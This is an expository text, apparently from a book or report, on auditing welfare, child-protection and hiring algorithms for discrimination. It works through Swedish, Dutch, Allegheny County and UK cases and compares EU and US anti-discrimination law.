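A planted control tests whether the analysis could have found bias at all. The auditor adds a disparity of known size and checks that the method recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 in the triage rankings and recovered 0.48 and 0.19. They could not distinguish planted disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero, and the dispute with earlier studies is about effects of roughly that size. Planting a disparity in the rankings also cannot show that the models associated the names with ethnicity. Asking the models to guess each person's ethnicity from the name would test that separately.

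### Whether race can change alone

Some scholars reject the idea of changing a person's race while everything else stays the same. They argue that race is partly made up of how others have treated someone, so it affects schooling, neighbourhood, work and the meaning of achievements. Suppose two candidates have the same grades, but one earned them at a school where teachers expected little of pupils of her race. The same grades may then be evidence of different ability. On this view, a test that holds grades fixed relies on an assumption about what counts as equal merit, and a system that passes it may still be unfair.

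A modest reply is that the test changes a signal, not a person. Barach gives this reply, saying that his audit measures how a scoring system responds to its inputs, not causes in the world. The reply works well when the complaint is that a system uses a signal it should ignore. An Italian insurer charges more when a customer changes "Milan" to "Naples" on a form, and showing this doesn't require a theory of what it means to be Neapolitan. The reply works less well for the candidate with the hard-won grades, because her complaint is about how the system treats an input that the test doesn't change.

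## Measuring disparities in real decisions

A paired test holds an applicant's grades, income and address fixed, so it misses any disparity that a system produces through them. An agency's decision log can reveal those disparities because it records whom the system scored and flagged, what officials did next and what they found. An applicant born abroad may also have a low income, a recent address and irregular work, and the log includes the combined effect of all of these. It also includes the effect of officials' decisions. The Dutch student-grant formula made students with a non-European background twice as likely to get a high score, but they were 6.2 times as likely to be chosen by caseworkers for a visit.

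An audit of such records, often called an outcome audit, measures the size of a disparity but seldom reveals its cause.

### Steps in an outcome audit

1. Choose the comparison population, which should be the people the system could have selected. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 13.5% of residents are Black, but about half of the reports to the child protection office involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. An auditor who compared investigations with residents would measure who gets reported as well as whom the county investigates.
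2. Link the records to group data lawfully.
3. Calculate each group's selection and error rates, with a measure of uncertainty. One method, the bootstrap, draws a new sample of the same size from the records, so that some records appear twice and others not at all. It recalculates the gap, then repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much of the gap could be chance.
4. Compare the results with those of the earlier process on similar cases, which Amsterdam's pilot did not allow.
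5. Compare them with random selection, preferably using officials who do not know which files the system chose.

Audits often stop at the second step. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act allows some use of such data where it is strictly necessary to detect bias, but Holstege and colleagues note that lawyers remain unsure how the two laws fit together. One solution is for a statistics office to match the records and release only totals. Statistics Netherlands did this for the student grants, rounding counts to the nearest ten and publishing nothing on groups of fewer than ten people.

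Agencies may also hesitate because they are unsure which methods they may use. The Swedish government acknowledged that this uncertainty was holding back work on discrimination at the seven agencies examined in the Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026).

### People nobody checked

Error rates are harder to calculate than selection rates, because an agency normally learns the truth only about people it investigates. The hypothetical city in the first section checked all 2,000 applications once, but in normal use it would check only the 470 that its system flagged. It could still calculate the false discovery rate, which concerns only flagged people. It could not calculate the false positive rate, which also requires the number of sound applications among those the system did not flag.

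Random checks can supply an estimate. Suppose investigators examine 200 unflagged applications from each group:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Applications not flagged | 850 | 680 |
| Errors found in 200 random checks | 9 | 12 |
| Estimated errors missed | 850 × 9/200 = 38 | 680 × 12/200 = 41 |
| Estimated false positive rate | 90/902 = 10% | 160/799 = 20% |
| Estimated true positive rate | 60/98 = 61% | 160/201 = 80% |

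These estimates are close to the true rates, but some are less certain than others. For applicants born abroad, the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60. Across that range, the false positive rate varies only from 19.5% to 20.5%, but the true positive rate varies from 73% to 89%. A small random sample can therefore show which group is needlessly investigated more often, but it takes a much larger one to show which group's errors the system misses more often.

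The method assumes that investigators examine random files as closely as flagged ones. If they search harder in flagged files, they will find more errors in them, and the system will look more accurate than it is.

### Sweden's parental benefit

Sweden pays a temporary allowance to parents who miss work to care for a sick child. Lighthouse Reports obtained records from the supervisory body ISF on 6,129 people whose applications the Social Insurance Agency investigated in 2017. The agency had used its model to select 5,082 of them and had picked the other 1,047 at random.

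The journalists used the random cases to estimate how many mistakes the model had missed in each group, which the agency had never measured. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, so the journalists assumed that men made up the same share of the 977,730 applicants. They estimated each group's total mistakes in the same way, then subtracted those that the model had caught. They tested the differences between groups with 10,000 bootstrap samples.

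| Comparison | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of false positive rates | Ratio of correct flags as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below to above the median | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence is strongest for women. The model selected them more often than men and was wrong more often when it flagged them, but there was no sign in the random sample that they made more mistakes. However, that sample could not rule out a small difference. If a fifth of each sex made mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about five percentage points either way. The model selected only about 0.5% of applicants, and a ranking that picks so few can turn a small difference in risk into a much larger difference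 in selection.

Flags on people with a foreign background were more often correct than flags on people with a Swedish background, but among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged. A higher rate of mistakes in the group could produce this pattern, though Lighthouse Reports found that the group's share of the flags exceeded its share of the mistakes in the random sample. The journalists had neither the code nor the inputs, so they could not say what caused any of the gaps. They also received the data on each characteristic in a separate file, so they could not examine combinations such as women with a foreign background.

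The agency did not dispute the findings or the method. It replied that being wrongly selected was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision, and that its models were more accurate than random selection. The first argument is weak, because an investigation can delay money and intrude on a family. When the journalists ran the 2017 data through the agency's own equal-treatment procedure, the model passed. Only people with higher education, whose share had halved, failed the first test, and no group failed the second.

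The agency's fraud labels are also uncertain. In a random sample, its caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications. They did not examine intent, but the agency classed every application with two or more such days as deliberate fraud. Nearly a quarter of the faulty applications met that threshold, while just over 6% would meet a threshold of four days.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article. In September the welfare agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to resume. IMY closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’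 AI model*, the welfare agency said it stopped using the model because it wanted to assess whether it complied with the AI Act, and because employers now send it absence data directly, which it expects to be fairly accurate.

### Auditing without group data

When an auditor has no group data, a program can search for groups that a system treats differently. Holstege and colleagues built such a tool and tested it on more than 250,000 Dutch students. The tool is called unsupervised because nobody tells it which groups to look for.

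The auditor first chooses what to compare. Here it was the share of students whom the formula labelled high risk, since inspectors' findings existed for only 3,179 students. The tool then works as follows:

1. It sets aside 20% of the records for testing and puts all the others in one cluster.
2. It finds the cluster in which the chosen measure varies most. For a yes-or-no label, this is the cluster closest to an even split.
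3. It divides that cluster in two. Each half has a centre made of its most common answers, and each student joins the centre with which they share the most answers.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until further splits would make the clusters too small.
5. It assigns the reserved students to the nearest centres and tests whether the differences hold for them.

The last step is needed because a program that searches for unequal groups will find some by chance. The researchers also made the test stricter to account for the number of clusters compared.

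For 2014, they left out 34,050 students for whom the formula had given no risk category. The tool sorted the remaining 214,599 into three clusters:

| Typical students | Number | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
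| More often vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The researchers added the final column, from Statistics Netherlands, only after the tool had finished. It shows that the tool would have led auditors to look in the right place.

The test was fairly easy, though, because the tool sorted students by education, age and distance from their parents, the same three facts the formula used to calculate most of the score. Large differences in the share labelled high risk were therefore likely. Someone reading the formula could also have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would score highly. The tool should be more useful for a complicated model whose effects nobody can predict by reading it.

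The high-risk cluster also only partly matched an ethnic group. The percentages imply that about 59% of its students did not have a non-European background, and that about 65% of the students who did were in the other two clusters. Without outside statistics, an auditor would have seen only that the formula treated vocational students who lived near home more harshly. People who know the schools and neighbourhoods would then have to work out which protected groups such students belong to, and lawyers would have to consider whether the agency had a good reason for the difference. Holstege and colleagues say that the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination and should serve as a starting point for that discussion.

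### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The audits of Sweden's model and the Dutch formula each compare groups under a single system. Determining whether a system worsens disparities requires comparing decisions made before and after its introduction. Allegheny County has unusually good records for this comparison.

When someone reports that a child is being neglected, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The model does not use race. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves the screener's decision not to. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the score cannot affect whether the county investigates those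 reports.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. Because the county could calculate scores retroactively for reports from 2013 onwards, the researchers could also compare families with the same score. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After the tool was introduced, the gap fell by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, where the default applies, it fell by 6.0 points, or 65%.

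For removals within three months, the researchers used the abuse reports as a control group. They subtracted the change in the racial gap among abuse reports from the change among neglect reports, a method called difference-in-differences. This method removes the effect of anything that altered both gaps equally, such as a general effort to keep more Black children at home. The estimated fall was 1.7 points, about half the earlier gap. This estimate is less certain than the one for investigations, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to roughly no change.

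A gap can also close because decisions about one group get worse. To check this, the researchers counted mistakes in two ways:

| Share of all neglect reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child entered foster care within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no child entered foster care within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |

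Both kinds of mistake became rarer for both groups, which supports the researchers' view that the tool improved decisions, but the racial gaps in mistakes barely changed. Missed cases remained about 1.5 percentage points more common among reports involving Black children, and needless investigations remained 5 to 6 points more common. The drop in missed cases was proportionally larger for white children, which suggests that the county closed part of the gap by investigating more high-risk white families.

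Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they helped build the tool and still work with the county. The researchers report no other change in screening at the time. The county's published evaluations are more cautious. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) also found smaller racial differences, but credited both the tool and "surrounding policy and practice changes". Outside researchers carried out an earlier evaluation under contract, which Allegheny County (2019) published. They found that the initial gains in accuracy faded faster for Black children, and noted that the county had changed its rules on home visits to young children during the same period.

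The studies also differ on whether screeners became more consistent. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports no improvement in consistency among 11 call screeners, but Rittenhouse and colleagues, who had more years of data and 29 screeners, found that racial gaps varied less from one screener to the next. In their yearly figures, the overall gap in investigations narrowed at first and then widened again, though it stayed narrower among the highest scores.

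An earlier critique, the American Civil Liberties Union's *The Devil is in the Details*, examines how the tool's design choices can function as policy decisions. One such choice is to predict a child's removal from home, which officials and a court decide, so any prejudice in past removals could enter the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues also used foster care placements to measure missed cases. They argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often officials remove children wrongly, since investigators never see the score. That is a good defence of comparisons over time, but it does not make removal a fair measure of danger for both races.

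Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reached an apparently opposite result. According to NCJA's *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system’s struggle*, they found that the tool alone would have recommended investigating nearly a third of cases involving Black children and under 21% of those involving white children, and that social workers reduced the difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the county never meant the tool to decide alone. The two findings are compatible. The gap was about 12 percentage points for the tool alone, 10.9 for screeners before the tool and about 7.6 for screeners with it, though the samples differ. On this evidence, screeners using the tool produced a smaller gap than either did alone, which is a reason to keep the screeners rather than trust the score by itself.

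Evidence from elsewhere is limited but points the same way. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 counties in eight states that used risk models during investigations. Confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1%, mainly among Black and Hispanic children and those at low risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn other agencies not to assume they would get Allegheny's results, because much of the improvement there seems to come from the default rule.

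### What Britain publishes

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to assess requests for an advance, an early payment to someone who has just claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives results for the year to March 2025, but only as ratios between groups. DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee refused the payment.

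| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

DWP treats a result as good if both ratios lie on the same side of 1. It concluded that the model worked less well than expected for older claimants and said it would retrain the model, but judged it reasonable to keep using the model in the meantime. It reasoned that a person always makes the decision, and that the median delay was one day for requests that the model referred and an employee then approved.

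The ratios reveal more than this test suggests. Let R be a group's referral ratio, K its ratio for correct referrals, and P the unpublished share of the comparison group's referrals that were correct. The ratio of false positive shares is then

R × (1 − K × P) / (1 − P)

If K is below 1, the result is larger than R for any value of P. People aged 55 to 65 were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to be referred for a request that an employee then approved. DWP rated the result for couples as good because both ratios were below 1. But couples were more likely than single claimants to be referred needlessly if more than about 21% of the referrals of single claimants were correct.

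The official transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds how many requests the model refers. The fairness figures set a limit, however. Claimants aged 66 and over were 49.24 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44. Since no group can have a referral rate above 100%, the rate for the younger group was at most about 2%. (The older group made up only 0.1% of the data, so DWP advises caution about its ratio.)

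DWP mixes randomly chosen requests with the model's referrals and does not tell employees which are which, which should limit bias in their decisions. It reports that the model finds fraudulent requests 2.9 times as effectively as the random sample. It describes this sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". That cannot mean half of each unless the results were reweighted, because the ratio for an unweighted half-and-half sample could not exceed 2. In a letter to MPs, DWP said it has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. It put the model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests.

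Age is the only protected characteristic in the published analysis. DWP could not measure disparities by ethnicity, sex and some other characteristics because too few of the claimants referred had answered the optional equality questions. DWP says that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes it. According to Computer Weekly, an internal assessment from February 2024 found significant disparities for every protected characteristic analysed, and it counted disability, marital status and nationality among them.

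DWP also runs checks that are separate from the advances model. A Targeted Case Review examines whether an existing Universal Credit claim is correct, while a fraud investigation concerns suspected dishonesty. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and for the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It listed the case reviews as a separate activity and gave no group rates. This is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests for a payment decision, but without group rates outsiders cannot check whether the reviews affect some groups more than others.

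DWP does have large random samples. It estimates fraud and error by sampling claims, and the benefits sampled in 2025–26 made up 91% of benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The estimates give the share of money overpaid on each benefit (8.5% for Universal Credit), so they cannot serve as a base rate for a protected group. They also depend on how officials label mistakes. Since 2018–19, the National Audit Office has objected that DWP blames claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits that DWP's own records already show.

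In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens living in Britain, closed an inquiry into the advances model without further action. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that DWP had assured it, through classified information, that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that the model put the European citizens it protects at no increased risk of disadvantage. However, the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, and leaving out nationality does not rule out such a disparity because other inputs can act as proxies for it. The published ratios do not separate European citizens from other foreign nationals, so nobody can use them to test the IMA's conclusion.

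## Deciding whether an assumption is discriminatory

Whether an assumption about a group is discriminatory depends on what the decision is for and who is harmed when the assumption does not fit a person. An agency can accept every figure in an audit and still defend its system by arguing that the groups really do differ. But acting on an assumption can be unlawful even if it is true, and a false assumption can be harmless.

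### Four questions about a generalisation

1. Is it true of the people the system scores now? Education was linked to misuse of Dutch student grants in 2014, but not in 2017.
2. Does it improve predictions once the system has its other inputs? The foreign school certificate in the hypothetical city did not, once birthplace was known.
3. Is it relevant to the decision? Austria's job-seeker model predicted who would find work, not whom support would help.
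4. Is it fair to apply it to an individual who may be an exception?

Data can show whether a generalisation is true and useful if the labels are sound. Whether the generalisation is relevant depends on the purpose of the decision, which the agency has to state. People who agree on these points can still disagree about whether using it is fair.

The same rule, such as sorting people by surname, can also be fair in one task and unfair in another. Stinson calculated from US census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Alphabetical queues at a conference desk harm nobody, but alphabetical lists delayed some Toronto pupils' online classes. Stinson once supervised an exam room where all but one of about 80 students were Asian, because the university had sorted the class by surname. The sorting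 did not disadvantage these students, because their room had the same light, paper and desks as the others.

### The case for group averages and the case against

Defenders of group statistics point out that every prediction generalises. Even a lender that studies a borrower's own repayment record relies on how other people with similar records behaved. Forbidding an accurate input also moves costs to other people. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of young men and young women, and pays an average of €900 a year in claims for each man and €600 for each woman. If it must charge everyone €750, women pay €150 more than their group's average claims, and a careful woman could reasonably object.

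Critics reply that borrowers are at least partly responsible for their repayment records, but cannot change their birthplace or prove that the group average does not describe them. The average may also result from earlier unfairness, such as employers' reluctance to hire women, and a policy based on it can widen the gap between groups. The same people may also face the same generalisation at the bank, the benefits office and the border, so that small disadvantages add up to a large one.

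Relying on group averages is hardest to justify when the agency could easily get better information about the individual. A city that can check an applicant's payslips has little excuse for guessing her income from her nationality. Life expectancy is a harder case because nobody can know in advance when a particular person will die.

### Pensions and insurance

An assumption is harder to judge when it is true on average, as in the US Supreme Court case *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department took 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension, because women on average live longer and so collect for more years. The Court accepted that women live longer on average but ruled that the higher contributions broke Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, because the law protects individuals and many women die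 earlier than the average man.

Groups with different averages can overlap more than people expect. Suppose women die at 85 on average and men at 82, and ages at death in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of nine years. A randomly chosen man would then outlive a randomly chosen woman about 41% of the time.

With equal contributions, men as a group subsidise women. The department had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. If they all earned the same and the fund needed the same total, a man who had paid $100 and a woman who had paid $114.84 would each now pay about $102.50. The Court answered that group insurance always works this way, since healthy employees subsidise the medical care of sick ones. Chief Justice Burger, dissenting on this point, objected that a pension plan can estimate lifespans only from groups. He was right about the estimates, but a plan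 can average over all its members instead of over each sex.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Test-Achats* (2011) on narrower grounds. An EU directive required insurers to charge men and women equally, but let member states exempt insurers who had accurate statistics showing that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court held that an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment, and struck it down from 21 December 2012. The ruling concerned only sex, and did not decide that accurate statistics can never justify unequal treatment. Under the European Commission's guidance after the judgment, insurers can still use inputs that correlate with sex, such as engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right. The same condition distinguished variable income from the foreign certificate in the hypothetical city.

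### Testing a neutral-looking rule

Both cases concerned systems that used sex openly. Under EU law, an organisation accused of indirect discrimination can defend a neutral-looking rule by justifying it in four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: the rule serves a real and lawful purpose.
2. Suitability: it helps to achieve that purpose.
3. Necessity: no less harmful measure would achieve it as well.
4. Proportionality: the benefit is large enough to justify the harm to the group.

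The American test under Title VII is called disparate impact. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. As a rule of thumb, guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of a disparity.

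Suppose the hypothetical city recruits investigators, and a programmer writes a rule rejecting anyone who has been out of work for more than 12 months in the past five years, on the assumption that they have lost their skills. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, the rule rejects 10% of the men and 30% of the women, many of whom had been caring for children. Earlier intakes suggest that, among both men and women, 15% of people with such a gap fail the training, compared with 10% of everyone else. The city could instead give applicants a one-hour skills test.

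| | Career-gap rule | Skills test |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 900 | 810 |
| Women who pass | 700 | 790 |
| Women's pass rate divided by men's | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Rejected people who would have completed the training | 340 of 400 | 260 of 400 |
| Accepted people who fail the training | 160 of 1,600 | 80 of 1,600 |

The premise is true and relevant to the job. In Europe, the rule's aim would count as legitimate, and the rule would probably count as suitable because it slightly lowers the failure rate. It would not count as necessary, because the skills test halves the number of failures with almost no disparity. Even without the skills test, the city would struggle to show that the rule is proportionate, because 85% of the people it rejects would have done well.

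In the United States, the ratio of 0.78 falls below four-fifths, so a claimant would have good evidence of a disparity. The city might persuade a court that completing the training matters, though a five-point difference is weak support for an absolute bar. The claimant could then propose the skills test as an alternative. An American claimant has to find such an alternative, often without access to the employer's data. In Europe, the employer has to defend the necessity of its rule once the claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, a difference that matters for audits.

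The European test is stricter for some characteristics. According to the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), the Netherlands' national human rights institute first asks whether a risk profile distinguishes directly or indirectly by race or nationality, then whether the distinction is justified. The institute accepts no justification for a direct distinction by race and requires a very strong one for an indirect distinction. The dispute over the French benefits model concerns the same questions of aim and necessity.

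### What remains of the American test

Federal agencies have largely stopped applying the disparate-impact test. An executive order of April 2025 told them to "deprioritize enforcement" wherever a law includes disparate-impact liability, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, as the law firm Dorsey (2025) reports. A later Justice Department opinion called the commission's disparate-impact guidelines unlawful, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026).

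In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact test from its rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The departments of transport, agriculture, labour and the interior have made similar changes, according to the National Law Review. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of the test for credit, effective 90 days after publication (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The housing department proposed dropping its disparate-impact rules in January 2026 (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*).

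None of this repeals the laws themselves. Job applicants can still sue under Title VII, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that some state laws forbid practices with a disparate impact. Massachusetts relied on state enforcement in its settlement with the student lender Earnest, three months after the executive order. The order also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides such state laws, so states may become less able to enforce them. In housing, the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and an agency cannot undo that decision by deleting its own rules.

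Benefit claimants have the least protection. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* points out that, since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private plaintiffs have been able to use Title VI only against intentional discrimination. That left federal investigations as the main way to challenge an unintended disparity in a welfare model. Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026) argues that a law limited to intentional discrimination is a poor fit for algorithms, because intent is less likely and harder to prove. An American could therefore use federal law to challenge the career-gap rule, but probably not a similar rule that decided whose benefits to investigate.

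Employers still have a reason to measure disparities, because statistics showing them may now serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the National Law Review. But an employer that set a separate cut-off for each race would risk being accused of intentional discrimination by people held to a higher cut-off.

### What the law asks auditors to examine

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated hiring or promotion tool must have an independent auditor examine it within the year before its use, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also does not require the auditor to check whether the tool selects good candidates, and a tool that selected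 candidates at random would produce ratios close to 1.

For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can miss a disparity at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, but the 100 highest scorers are 90 men and 10 women. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only those 100, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.11.

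The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Their technical documentation must cover the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and "what the system is designed to optimise for". That would include France's €600 target for overpayments and the reason for it.

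| | New York City | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| In application | Since July 2023 | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products |
| Main evidence | Ratios of selection rates | Documentation, data checks, logs and risk assessments |
| Target | Not examined | The provider must document it |
| Rules written entirely by people | Not covered | Not covered |
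| Source code | Not examined | Authorities can demand it in limited circumstances |
| What the public sees | The ratios | Mainly a register entry |

The European duties were due to start in August 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed them partly so that companies would first have the technical standards they need. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which should help agencies that were unsure whether they could measure disparities. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, and the Dutch data protection authority relied only on those laws when it found against DUO.

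Both laws leave a gap for systems that only follow rules written by people. New York's rules cover only tools in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude those that only follow rules defined by people. The career-gap rule, the student-grant formula and the program at St George's would probably all fall outside both laws. The European Commission's 2025 guidance leaves some doubt about whether the Act covers even simple methods such as logistic regression.

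Dutch human rights guidance has a wider scope than either statute because it starts from the effect on people instead of the technology. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025) describes a duty to prevent indirect distinctions and includes duties for selections that officials make without a computer. A public body has to check its criteria and monitor their effects whether a model or a manager chose them. This scope is better for an auditor examining assumptions, though the institute says that preventing discrimination will also take legislation and binding supervision.

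### The Dutch advice to stop

In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a Dutch state commission set up after the childcare benefits scandal, advised the government to stop all current and planned data-driven profiling in public services. *Principes voor profilering* (2026) recommends checking people at random or checking everyone instead. The commission argues that agencies often break the law when they profile, that citizens seldom know a score exists, and that evidence that profiling works is often missing. It also doubts that agencies can police themselves. By March 2026 they had classed only 38 of the 1,392 algorithms in the national register as high-risk.

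Two of the commission's arguments apply even to an accurate model. One is that checks by different agencies can accumulate on the same households. If five agencies each check 5% of households, chosen independently at random, about one household in 860 gets three or more checks. If all five rank households by similar inputs, the same 5% could get all five checks. Each agency might still find its own checks proportionate, so the commission wants a central regulator to look at the combined burden.

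Agencies also measure success by the offences they find, although the purpose of enforcement is to get people to follow the rules. Suppose 6% of a group of 2,000 people and 3% of a group of 8,000 misuse a benefit, 360 people in all. The agency moves all its checks to the smaller group. Misuse there falls to 5%, but it rises to 3.5% in the larger group, where people no longer expect a check. The agency now finds misuse in 5% of its checks instead of 3.6%, but the number of people misusing the benefit has risen to 380. Nobody has shown that Dutch claimants behave this way, but an agency that counts only successful checks could not tell whether they do.

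The commission says that if the government continues profiling, it should first prove that each use is necessary and proportionate and has no discriminatory effect. The commission supports collecting data to reveal inequality, but only with people's explicit consent. If too few people agree, as with the optional equality questions in Britain, the data might not reveal inequality.

In 2025 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties had taken a more favourable view, calling risk profiles sometimes useful and effective under strict safeguards. The government was still planning its response to the commission in October 2026, according to its *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026*. The education minister has promised an independent review of DUO's planned risk model before the agency uses it (Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*).

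### The case for keeping risk-based selection

A good model can spare innocent people from unnecessary checks, including those in the group it flags most often. The hypothetical city's first model flagged 470 applications and found 220 of the 300 errors. The table compares it with 470 random checks and with an invented weaker model that flags the same number of applications from each group.

| 470 checks | Errors found | Sound applications checked, born locally | Sound applications checked, born abroad |
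|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 220 | 90 | 160 |
| Random selection | 70 | 212 | 188 |
| Weaker model | 110 | 120 | 240 |

Random selection treats both groups alike, but it leads to more needless investigations in each group than the first model does. To find 220 errors at random, the city would have to check about 1,470 applications, including about 590 sound ones from people born abroad. An applicant born abroad who wants to avoid a needless investigation should therefore prefer the first model, despite its unequal false positive rates.

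With the weaker model, the opposite is true for people born abroad, even though the model still finds more errors than random checks would. An agency that relies on this argument therefore has to compare its system with random checks for each group separately, and few have done so. When a Dutch MP asked for objective research comparing the two methods, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations had only an exploratory study, which it considered too limited for general conclusions.

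Checking everyone removes the need to choose whom to check, and computers make this easy when the agency only has to compare a claim with an employer's records. But checking everyone does not by itself make a system safe. Gilman describes Michigan's MiDAS system, which accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud over two years without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, partly because the system worked from incomplete data and did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes.

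An agency can also select files because of a specific contradiction, such as a declared income that differs from the employer's figure. The Dutch institute defines risk profiling as checking people on general criteria without concrete suspicion, so this kind of check would probably not count as risk profiling. The agency would be asking the applicant about something in her own file, but it would still have to watch for defaults and record-keeping that produce false contradictions more often for some groups.
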